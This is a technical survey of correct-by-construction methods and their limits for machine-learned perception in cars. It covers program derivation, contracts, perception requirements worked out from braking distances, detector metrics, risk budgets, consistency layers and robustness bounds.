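# Correct-by-construction safety for machine-learned perception in cars

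## What correct by construction means, and where learned perception departs from it

A program or system is correct by construction when its builders derive it from a precise specification through steps that each preserve the specified properties. The finished product then has those properties for every input that the builders' assumptions cover, so nobody needs to establish them afterwards by testing. The idea dates from computer science in the late 1960s, and control engineers have since applied it to driving functions such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

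Cars increasingly depend on machine-learned perception, which fits the correct-by-construction method badly. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use it to find pedestrians, vehicles and signs. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets so that the function reproduces labelled examples. Nobody derives such a network from a definition of a pedestrian, because nobody has a usable definition. Researchers can prove narrower claims: that a network's output stays the same under small changes to the image, that a fixed rule around the network errs on the cautious side, or that a car keeps its distance as long as perception errors stay within a bound. Each proof rests on assumptions, and much of the work is finding out whether they hold on a real road.

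### Deriving a program from its specification

Programmers usually test software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Testing can reveal bugs, but Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Even a routine with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs, and a machine testing a billion pairs per second would need almost six centuries to try them all.

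A proof covers all inputs at once, but if the code comes first, someone has to find a proof for a program that wasn't written with one in mind. Dijkstra wanted the proof and the program to grow "hand in hand", with the programmer deciding what a convincing proof would look like and then writing a program to fit it. He had already worked this way in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968). In his example there, a producer puts portions of data into a shared buffer and a consumer takes them out, but the consumer must never take from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduces a number n and adjusts it whenever the program adds or removes a portion, so that n always equals the number of portions in the buffer. The requirement becomes n ≥ 0. Adding a portion can't violate it. Removing one keeps n ≥ 0 only if n ≥ 1 beforehand, so the program must make the consumer wait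 when n = 0, and the rest of the synchronisation code follows from that.

According to *Correct by construction* (2018), Dijkstra's structured programming of 1969, which banned the "goto" jump, went from heresy to orthodoxy in a few years, but Tony Hoare's logic, the only available way to verify structured programs, proved difficult in practice. Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) presented a more usable calculus, based on the weakest precondition. For a program S and a desired final condition R (the postcondition), the weakest precondition wp(S, R) is the condition on the starting state that is necessary and sufficient for S to finish in a state where R holds. Dijkstra uses it to derive a program that finds the larger of two numbers. A speed limiter needs a program that finds the smaller, which can be derived in the same way.

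Let r be the speed that the driving function requests, L the limit, and c the command that goes to the motor. The precondition is that r and L are both valid, non-negative numbers. The postcondition is

R: c ≤ L and c ≤ r and (c = r or c = L).

Only the first part expresses the safety requirement. A program that always set c to zero would satisfy it, but the car would never move. The other parts rule out that solution and also stop the limiter from making the car go faster than requested.

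Now try the assignment c := r. To find its weakest precondition, replace c by r everywhere in R. This gives r ≤ L and r ≤ r and (r = r or r = L), which simplifies to r ≤ L. So this assignment is right exactly when the request is within the limit. The same substitution for c := L gives L ≤ r. Each condition becomes the guard of its assignment:

if r ≤ L then c := r; if L ≤ r then c := L.

For any two numbers, at least one guard is true, and if both are true, the two assignments give the same result. The program is the clamp c = min(r, L), and the steps that derived it also prove it correct.

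In this toy example, r could be "not a number", a special value that computer arithmetic produces for operations such as zero divided by zero. Every ordering comparison with this value is false, so neither guard would hold and the derived program would abort. A limiter casually written as "if r > L then c := L, else c := r" would pass the invalid value straight to the motor. The precondition excludes this case, but someone has to ensure that the precondition holds. The proof also doesn't establish that L matches the speed limit on the road. If a network reads a 30 sign as 80 and writes 80 into L, the derivation remains valid and the car drives at 80.

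Dijkstra did not claim that all programs should be developed this way. He wrote that branches like the one above are close to routine, but that loops still require the programmer to invent a suitable invariant, a relation that every pass through the loop preserves.

### Refinement and contracts

Larger systems need derivation in stages. In the refinement calculus, which Ralph-Johan Back originated in 1978, a developer treats a specification as an abstract program that may not be executable, then turns it into executable code through transformations that each preserve correctness. From 1986 onwards, Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract" brought a related discipline to everyday programming in his Eiffel language. The caller of a routine must meet its precondition, and the routine must then deliver its postcondition. Developers often have the program check these conditions during debugging,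 then switch the checks off in the released version to make it faster.

Engineers who combine hardware, software and physical parts use a more general form, the assume-guarantee contract. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for such contracts, defines one as a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. A component implements the contract if it delivers G whenever its environment meets A. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) adopts the definition that one contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, a speed limiter that accepts any number as a request and stays 2 km/h below the limit refines one that accepts only requests up to 200 km/h and stays at or below the limit. An engineer can replace the second limiter with the first without redoing the proof of the whole system.

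Contracts also compose, so a proof about one component can be used in a proof about the whole car. Suppose a planner's contract assumes that distance errors stay below one metre, and a perception component's contract guarantees this in daylight. The combined system still depends on daylight and on the planner's other assumptions, but it no longer needs a separate assumption about distance errors because the perception component guarantees the limit.

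The method works well for control. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) relies on a controlled invariant set, a set of vehicle states from which some available command always keeps the vehicle inside the set. An optimisation step then balances a performance-oriented controller against the need to stay inside. The result is correct by construction "under a clearly delineated set of assumptions". The states are quantities such as speed, gap to the car ahead and position in the lane, which the perception system largely has to supply on a real road.

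### From the camera to the brakes

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automated emergency braking as its running example of a sense-plan-act loop. A sensor first measures the scene. A camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels and three colour values per pixel produces about 6.2 million numbers per frame. A neural network takes those numbers and returns a list of objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian", usually a confidence score, and a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the reported object. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that twenty boxes in twenty frames become one pedestrian with a position and a velocity. The result is what Rueß and Burton call a context model, which contains the positions, bounding boxes and motion vectors of the objects around the car. The planner uses this model to choose a manoeuvre, and a controller turns the manoeuvre into braking and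 steering. End-to-end systems, such as an experimental one from Nvidia that they cite, go from sensor data to control commands without these separate stages, so an engineer has no intermediate output to specify.

The tracker changes the effect of a detection error. It can bridge a single dropped frame by extrapolating the pedestrian's path, but it can also add delay. If the camera delivers ten frames per second and the tracker waits for three consecutive detections before it reports an object to the planner, the report arrives 0.2 seconds after the first detection. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost three metres in that time.

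Engineers judge a detector by comparing its output with the ground truth, the actual state of the scene. In practice, they use labels in a dataset, which are boxes that people or other software drew and can be wrong. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap area of two boxes divided by the area they cover together. If a label is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector reports a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 3,000 pixels, the combined area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. Engineers count a box as having found the object if its IoU is above a threshold, often 0.5.

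A missed detection is a real object that the perception component does not report. A test can only count labels without a matching box, so it does not count a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the network overlooked. Measured miss rates also apply only to a particular operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers design the driving function. A miss rate measured on dry motorways in daylight is not evidence of the miss rate on city streets in rain.

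### Where the derivation stops

Dijkstra's calculus works backwards from the desired result, and Rueß and Burton apply it to a car. They write S for the safe states and compute wp(controller)(S), the weakest condition on the context model under which the controller keeps the vehicle in S. That condition becomes the postcondition for perception. Ignoring delays, suppose a car at 50 km/h needs 12 metres to stop and its controller brakes when the reported distance falls to 15 metres. The car stops in time if the reported distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 3 metres. A missed detection violates the condition because it leaves the controller with no distance to act on.

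So the requirement on perception can be quite clear. The next step back would be to derive the program that computes distance from pixels. The calculus can't do this, because the postcondition refers to the true distance in the street and the program receives only an array of colour values.

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, spell out the difficulty. They would like to prove that for any image containing pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle, the car detects and avoids all of them. When they try to write this formally for a network f, they get

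∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x)).

The question mark after x stands for the set of relevant images. Every array of colour values is technically an image, but few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. The question mark after Φ stands for the property, which depends on whether x shows pedestrians and where. A procedure that could determine this from x without mistakes would already be a perfect detector, so anyone who could fill in the formula would not need the network.

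In Dijkstra's buffer example, the number n matched the buffer's contents because the program itself made every change to the buffer and updated n each time. A car's software does not control how many people are on the road ahead, so it cannot keep a count correct by updating it with each change. It must infer the number from the light that reaches its sensors.

Training replaces the missing specification with examples. Rueß and Burton describe the training data as a set of interpolation points: for these inputs, these outputs. A search procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error on those points. It may stop at a mediocre solution, the network may be wrong even on examples from its own training set, and the points leave open what should happen between them. This sits awkwardly with ISO 26262, the automotive standard for functional safety, because, as Rueß and Burton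 observe, current certification practice expects a correct and complete specification before the system operates. (ISO 21448, a newer companion, deals with hazards that arise without any fault.)

The main obstacle to proving that a neural network detects every pedestrian is that no formula describes pictures of pedestrians. Proofs are possible when the inputs have a clear meaning. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point to a neural network for collision avoidance between unmanned aircraft, for which researchers proved various safety properties. Its inputs are quantities like the position of the other aircraft, so people can write inequalities about them. Rueß and Burton note that for networks built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), the weakest precondition is, in principle, straightforward to compute. An engineer who computed it for a pedestrian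 detector would have an exact description of all pixel arrays for which the network reports a pedestrian, but could not check that this set contains every picture of a pedestrian.

One response is to specify the whole system instead of the detector. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) recommend this in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, where they question how anyone could specify a module that tells humans from other objects. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to write down and does not mention machine learning. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a testing toolkit, takes the same approach on the grounds that a formal specification for perception is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". This is sensible advice and gives testers something definite to check. But a proof that the car keeps its distance must still use a fact about how the detector's output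 relates to the street, and if nobody can derive that fact, the proof must include it as an assumption.

### A implies P

Every guarantee about learned perception therefore has the same general form:

for all inputs that satisfy A, the output satisfies P.

This is a conditional guarantee. It differs in kind from empirical validation, which estimates, through tests or road use, how often a system meets its requirement. It is also the contract (A, G) in another notation and, like a contract, is still true but guarantees nothing when A is false. To assess such a claim, a reader needs to know what P and A are and who checks A.

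Girard-Satabin and colleagues get around the problem with their own formula by including the simulator in the proof. Let g be the simulator and s a list of its settings, including the number and positions of pedestrians. Then "for every s, the network's output on the image g(s) is right for s" is a proper mathematical statement, and they proved one for a toy driving task. P is now precise because s records where the simulator put the pedestrians. The drawback is in A, because the proof covers only images the simulator can generate. Its value on the road therefore depends on whether real camera images resemble the simulated ones, which the proof cannot establish.

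*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) applies the phrase directly to learned vision and states both P and A. P is a bound on the error in the camera's estimated position and orientation relative to an object such as a stop sign. A requires a flat object of known geometry, a limited range of camera positions from which the whole object is visible and different positions produce distinguishable images, and a cap on how many pixels may deviate from the ideal picture. The method works because of these strict conditions, which a sign can meet because its shape can be written down, unlike a pedestrian's.

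Papers answer the third question least often. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) presents a method that corrects perception errors while the car drives. The method computes a set of possible true states from each perception output and assumes that the actual state is always in the set. On test data outside the training set, this assumption held in 91.2% of cases, and the formal argument does not apply to the other 8.8%. The method is still useful, since it corrected 73% of the unsafe cruise-control scenarios that perception errors had caused.

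Seshia and colleagues want the car itself to check A. They propose that designers look for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor efficiently while it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but they concede that a designer may have to accept a stronger one because it is easier to monitor. In perception, for example, a car cannot check the convenient assumption that its detector has reported every pedestrian, because it has no ground truth to compare with. It is much easier to check that it is daylight and the camera lens is clean, but somebody must then show that these conditions are sufficient for safety. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) apply the idea to the ODD. Design-time guarantees hold only inside the ODD, so a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, outputs or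 assumptions during driving, should detect when the car is about to leave it and trigger a safe fallback. They list keeping the false-alarm rate low among the main difficulties.

### Network, mechanism and vehicle

The most common proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, which means that every image within a small distance ε of one image x receives the same classification as x. Even an exact proof of this kind does not show that the classification is correct. A network that is robust around x and misses a pedestrian there will also miss the pedestrian in every image within ε of x.

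Other guarantees cover a mechanism around the network rather than the network itself. The speed clamp, for example, keeps the command within L for any valid number r. A safety post-processor, a fixed rule that makes the network's output more conservative, is another example. Rueß and Burton describe a more drastic arrangement, in which a monitor checks each action that the learned channel proposes and switches to a conventional safe channel if the action would break a safety rule. Engineers build the monitor, the switch and the safe channel by traditional methods, and the learned component is no longer in the safety-critical path. Rueß and Burton think this approach suits only a rather small class of systems. A monitor that checks whether braking is safe also needs information about what is on the road, and if that information comes from the same network, the monitor will miss the same objects.

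The guarantee that matters to passengers and pedestrians is that the car does not hit anyone, or at least keeps a stated distance. Proofs of this guarantee usually assume a bound on perception error, and Santa Cruz and colleagues criticise control methods for assuming such a bound instead of deriving it. The criticism is fair, but their own derivation depends on knowing the object's exact shape. For pedestrians the bound has to come from somewhere else, and a proof about the network does not automatically provide it. The braking controller above needs a distance error of at most 3 metres. A proof that the network still outputs the label "pedestrian" after a small change in every pixel's brightness does not bound that distance error.

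## Writing a property that perception can be held to

The 3-metre limit on distance error came from working backwards from the car's braking, and engineers can derive other perception requirements in the same way. They start with a hazard at the level of the whole vehicle, such as hitting a pedestrian crossing the road. Then they work out when the car must begin to brake and how many detection failures it can tolerate before then.

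### From a stopping distance to a number of frames

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), needs 0.5 seconds to react once the planner knows about a pedestrian, and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres.

(The 12 metres in the earlier example did not include the reaction time and was based on harder braking.) If the pedestrian first becomes visible at 40 metres, the car has 17 metres to spare, which it covers in about 1.2 seconds. At 10 frames per second, the camera delivers 12 frames in that time. The requirement on perception is therefore that the tracker reports the pedestrian to the planner within those 12 frames.

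The number of frames depends heavily on the road surface and the view of the pedestrian. The table assumes that a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s² and that a parked van can hide the pedestrian until the car is 25 metres away.

| Road | Pedestrian first visible at | Stopping distance | Time for detection | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 40 m | 23 m | 1.2 s | 12 |
| Wet | 40 m | 31 m | 0.6 s | 6 |
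| Dry | 25 m | 23 m | 0.1 s | 1 |
| Wet | 25 m | 31 m | none | 0 |

In the last case, no perception requirement can prevent the collision. Even if the planner learned of the pedestrian at once, the car would still reach them at 25 km/h. The car needs to drive more slowly past parked vans on wet roads. At about 41 km/h, it would have 0.3 seconds, or three frames, to detect the pedestrian.

Suppose the tracker needs three consecutive detections, as before, and the detector misses 10% of frames at random. The tracker then fails to report the pedestrian in time about once in 680 encounters with 12 frames, and about once in 19 with six. A miss rate that looks tolerable on a dry road can therefore be unacceptable on a wet one.

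Even these figures are optimistic, because misses tend to repeat from frame to frame. A pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall looks much the same in each one. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes road tests in which a person partly blocked the view of a stop sign. At 25 mph, the system systemically failed to detect the sign, which led to an unsafe condition. If a network misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame, it fails in at least one encounter in a hundred, however many frames it gets. A useful requirement must therefore limit runs of misses as well as the average miss rate.

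*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the requirement that the car stops at a crossing if a pedestrian is using it. For a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, the paper requires the detector to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. The detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five and must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

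An assessor can check numbers like these, and should check the 50 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in three seconds and 25 metres, yet they give a stopping distance of about 50 metres. The extra 25 metres would be a reasonable allowance for detection and reaction, but they should state it in the requirement. "One frame in five" is also ambiguous. Over a 50-frame approach, a detector could miss ten frames in a row and still comply. They probably mean at most one miss in any five consecutive frames, because they justify the limit by noting that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame.

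The people who train the detector also need to know how large a pedestrian appears at the required distance. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset from thermal cameras, calculates that a child one metre tall at 50 metres is 16.5 pixels high on one of its sensors and 23.3 on another. A test set of mostly nearby adults would provide little evidence of how well the detector finds such a child.

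### Why overlap scores are poor safety properties

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) show in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* that IoU can rank a dangerous box above a safe one. For a label 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box that covers only the left 30 pixels at full height has an IoU of 0.75 but leaves a quarter of the labelled area outside. A box 80 pixels wide and 120 high that contains the whole label has an IoU of 0.42, so a test with the usual threshold of 0.5 would reject it.

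Which box is safer depends on the planner. Cheng and colleagues consider one that keeps no safety buffer, treats everything outside the box as free road and never enters the box. With the first box, this planner may steer into the part of the pedestrian that sticks out. With the second, it can't hit the pedestrian. They therefore define a pedestrian detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box. In coordinates, this takes four comparisons: the predicted left edge must lie to the left of the labelled one, and so on for the other edges. (Read literally, "strictly" would reject a prediction that matches the label exactly, which can't be the intention. Cheng and colleagues keep the definition informal and invite readers to sharpen it.)

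A useless system can satisfy containment, just as a speed limiter can prevent speeding by always setting the speed to zero. A box covering the whole image contains every pedestrian, but the car would never move. An engineer who uses containment therefore needs a second property that limits the size of the box or the number of unnecessary stops. This second property matters when containment is achieved in the simplest way, with a fixed rule that enlarges every box the network reports.

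The definition also refers to the label rather than to the person the car has to avoid. If the annotator cut off an outstretched arm, a box can contain the label and still leave the arm outside. Cheng and colleagues found that their machine-checked safety argument failed until they added the claim that every label contains its pedestrian. Gauerhof and colleagues make this claim a requirement on the data. Each labelled box must include the entire pedestrian and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. Annotators may not meet this requirement reliably. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their second labels were only 81% consistent with their first.

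Mean average precision (mAP), the usual summary score for detectors, builds on IoU and leaves out more information than IoU does. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as engineers vary the confidence score needed to report a box. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object classes.

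*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins first requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres on the planned path, and to place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. He then combines these requirements with a limit on false detections into a single requirement, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. But a detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames, never finds it in the rest and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90. It would pass the combined requirement while failing the original 95% requirement. Hawkins says that engineers must justify the mAP threshold against the original requirements, but it would be simpler to test those requirements directly.

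A chain of requirements can also weaken at its last step when the scores are simpler. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, study a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a highway. They calculate that the lane detector needs an accuracy of at least 0.973, based on assumptions about how errors build up over successive frames. They then adopt 0.889 as a practical lower bound, citing other safeguards in the system and test results. The lower figure allows about four times as many wrong frames. The safeguards may well justify the difference, but then the safety argument depends on them and must include evidence of how much they contribute.

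### Four kinds of property

A full specification is unattainable, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification a viable alternative. An engineer can choose from four kinds of partial property, each with a different gap.

| Property | What an engineer can write down | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency of outputs | No object is both a car and a pedestrian | Whether the output matches the street |
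| Stability under small input changes | f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within ε of x | Whether f(x) was right, and what happens under larger changes |
| Bounded state-estimation error | Reported and true distance differ by at most 0.5 m | Pedestrians for whom there is no report, unless the property also requires one |
| Safety of the closed loop | The moving car always stays at least 1 m from every pedestrian | What the detector must do to make this happen |

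Consistency rules need no ground truth, so a car can check them while it drives. A violation proves that something is wrong. However, a detector that reports nothing satisfies most of these rules, and the rules can catch a missed pedestrian only if another output, such as the detections from an earlier frame, contradicts the miss.

Stability is the most convenient property to prove mathematically, but researchers have had trouble saying how large a "small" change should be. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) observed that nobody had defined the range systematically and proposed using human perception to set it. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. This range includes much larger changes than the almost invisible ones that robustness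 proofs usually cover.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the idea into requirements that a computer can check. About 2,000 people looked at images altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, and tried to recognise cars. The researchers measured each alteration on a scale of visual change that starts at 0, for changes that people can't see or that improve the image, and approaches 1 as the image loses its visual information. They then estimated the threshold t up to which human performance did not suffer. Their correctness-preservation requirement is

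m(altered images with visual change ≤ t) ≥ m(original images),

where m is a performance measure such as accuracy. For frost, t came out at 0.84. A companion requirement, prediction-preservation, concerns how often the network gives the same answer before and after the change, and its threshold for frost was 0.91. When Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, they found reliability gaps that existing methods had missed.

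This is a better property than stability under invisible changes, because drivers do encounter frost. It is still relative, though, so a network that recognises 60% of cars in both clear and frosted images meets the correctness requirement. Both sides of the inequality are also averages over many images, so testing it is empirical validation and provides little evidence about any particular pedestrian.

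Human performance can also be a low bar. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) cites an estimate that human train drivers can avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility, so a system that matched them would still hit most obstacles. Comparison with humans is more useful for deciding which images a network should handle than for deciding how many collisions are acceptable.

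An error bound is more useful to the control engineer, who can convert it into time. In the 50 km/h example, a car that overestimates the distance by 3 metres loses about two of its 12 frames. A bound can also limit how long an error lasts. Shahbeigi and colleagues require that the error in the car's estimated sideways position not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, which allows larger errors if they are brief enough for the steering to absorb. To test such a bound, engineers need accurate measurements of the true position from another source.

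Closed-loop safety is closest to what the public cares about. The top requirement in the lane-centring study is that the car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a simulator to test requirements on a whole braking system, made up of a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional controller. If the simulated car hits someone, developers can't tell from the collision alone whether the detector reported the pedestrian too late or the controller braked too gently. They need a separate requirement for the detector, and an argument that meeting it makes the car safe enough.

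### Linking crashes to missed frames

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for that argument, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts with an upper limit on the probability that, at any given moment, the car is in a crash caused by misperception, assuming all other components work as designed. Salay and colleagues divide this limit, as a risk budget, among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. For example, one pattern pairs waiting to turn left with failing to detect an oncoming car for several frames.

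For each pattern, the probability of a crash is a product of three factors:

exposure × misperception rate × crash rate.

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is how often the dangerous sequence of errors occurs in that scenario, and the crash rate is how often a crash follows. The sum over all patterns, plus an allowance for hazards that nobody identified, must stay within the budget. Salay and colleagues suggest starting that allowance from a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Using the remaining 0.6% makes sense only if automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers, which is doubtful because they make different mistakes.

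Only the misperception rate depends directly on the detector. Salay and colleagues split it by "perception-only conditions", such as rain or crowding, which make errors more likely without changing what the car has to do. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, lists such conditions for pedestrians: night, occlusion by vehicles, small or distant figures, motion blur, glare and dense crowds. His prototype identifies a crowd by the number of people detected, so if the detector under test supplies that count, a crowd it largely misses will be put in the wrong category. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead learns from data the conditions in which a detector is reliable and expresses them as a readable ODD.

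The last step moves from sequences of errors to single frames, which developers can test. Salay and colleagues demonstrate this step with a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A neural network called PointPillars detects vehicles from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, at 10 frames per second. The tracker loses a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. Physical analysis and simulation showed that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the approach.

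This means the developers need to measure the share of frames in which the detector misses the vehicle directly ahead. Errors elsewhere in the scene don't count. The general formula in the paper has a "not a member of" sign where the text requires "a member of", so anyone who implements it as printed will count the wrong frames. PointPillars missed the vehicle in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. After adding a margin for sampling error at the 99% level, Salay and colleagues used 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives a misperception rate of about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

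If the scenario occurs at every intersection, once every 500 metres, and every sequence with 14 or more misses ends in a crash, the probability of a crash is at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each state of the car. At ten states per second, that comes to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours of driving. No regulator would accept that as an actual crash rate, but it is an upper limit based on pessimistic assumptions. Its main use is to show where better evidence would help most.

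This example needs better evidence from crowded scenes, which contribute almost 90% of the bound, mostly because 67 frames are too few to rule out a high miss rate. If the detector had missed the same 4.5% in 1,479 crowded frames, the bound would have fallen more than eightfold without any change to the network.

The weakest assumption is that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. Suppose the detector can't recognise one stopped vehicle in a thousand, perhaps because it carries an odd load. The misperception rate is then at least 10⁻³, ten times the figure they calculated for all vehicles. Testing more frames of ordinary cars would not reveal the problem.

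## Building a guarantee into the network itself

Engineers can build two of these partial properties, consistent outputs and stability under small input changes, into a network. If the network has few enough possible inputs, they can also guarantee the right output for each one. The alternative is to train the network first and then look for a proof.

### Outputs that cannot contradict each other

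Suppose a network gives a traffic light a score between 0 and 1 for each colour and reports every colour that scores above 0.5. For one image it outputs r = 0.9 for red and g = 0.6 for green, so the planner receives a light that is both. An engineer can rule this out with a final layer that enforces r + g ≤ 1. If the scores already satisfy the inequality, the layer leaves them alone. Otherwise it replaces them with the nearest pair that does, by subtracting half the excess from each:

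r′ = r − (r + g − 1)/2, g′ = g − (r + g − 1)/2.

The excess here is 0.5, so the new scores are 0.65 and 0.35 and the network reports only red. Two scores above 0.5 add up to more than 1, so the layer prevents the network from reporting both red and green for any image, however it was trained. This step, called projection, works for any linear constraint a·y ≤ b on a list of outputs y. If a·y exceeds b, the layer subtracts (a·y − b)/‖a‖² times a from y. With several constraints, repairing one can break another, so the layer has to solve a small optimisation problem instead.

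Logical rules about many labels need a different kind of search. In *ROAD-R* (2022), Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues presented what they describe as the first public driving dataset with such rules. They added 243 rules to a set of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long. Every box around a road user or traffic light in the videos carries some of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the rules (214) forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists another example, that a traffic light cannot turn left. Other rules connect actions to road users. For example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two rules require every box to have an agent label and every agent except a traffic light to have a location label. Of the 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels,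 just under five million satisfy all the rules.

Giunchiglia and colleagues ran six existing video networks on the dataset, and more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule. All six networks labelled some lights both red and green, but such contradictions may account for only a small part of the 90%. Most predictions broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two, the rules requiring an agent and a location. Many violations may therefore come from boxes where no label scored above the threshold.

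One remedy is to penalize broken rules during training. In one version, the penalty for labelling a light both red and green is proportional to r × g, which is 0.54 for the scores above. The penalties often improved accuracy but never significantly reduced violations. The other is to correct the output afterwards with a MaxSAT solver, a program that finds the smallest change to the labels that satisfies every rule. This takes about a millisecond and guarantees that no violation remains.

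The correction's effect on accuracy depends on how the solver counts changes. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell for all six networks. A likely reason is that removing "red" and removing "green" each count as one change, so minimizing the number of changes does not favor keeping the correct label. Giunchiglia and colleagues then made a change count for more if the network usually gets that label right and had scored it confidently. With this weighting, the correction no longer reduced accuracy. Together with a training penalty, it raised the best network's mean average precision from 30.8 to 31.8 while eliminating all violations.

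Giunchiglia and colleagues describe the limits of two other designs that put the rules inside the network. A "coherent-by-construction" network can only enforce rules that contain at least one positive label, so it cannot enforce "not both red and green". MultiplexNet can handle a wider range of rules but needs a separate output transformation for each way of satisfying them. "Not both red and green" can be satisfied in two ways, no red or no green, so multiplying out 214 such rules would give 2²¹⁴ alternatives before any simplification.

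A consistent output can be more dangerous than a contradictory one. Suppose the light is red, but the network outputs 0.6 for red and 0.9 for green. The projection layer turns these into 0.35 and 0.65, and the planner receives a green light. Without the layer, the planner would have received contradictory labels, and it could have treated them as a fault and slowed down. An engineer who adds such a layer should therefore make it send the planner a warning whenever it changes the reported labels.

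The rules can also be wrong. British traffic lights show red and amber together before they turn green, so a rule that allows only one colour at a time would forbid a correct output. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every label in their dataset satisfied. They had to drop the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some incorrect labels violated it. They kept their rule about crossing, although a deer crossing the road would violate it.

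### A limit on how fast the scores can change

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If an image x changes by δ, the list of scores f changes by at most L times as much:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

The double bars stand for ordinary length: square every entry, add the squares and take the root.

Suppose the highest score is 2.1 for "pedestrian" and the next is 0.7 for "cyclist". The margin m is 1.4, and the class can change only if the margin shrinks to zero. The most efficient way to shrink it is to lower the first score and raise the second by the same amount d. This narrows the gap by 2d, while the list of scores moves a distance of √(d² + d²) = √2·d. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 times the distance the scores move, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖. The class cannot change as long as

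‖δ‖ < m/(√2·L).

This limit is the certified radius. With L = 1, it is 1.4/1.414 = 0.99.

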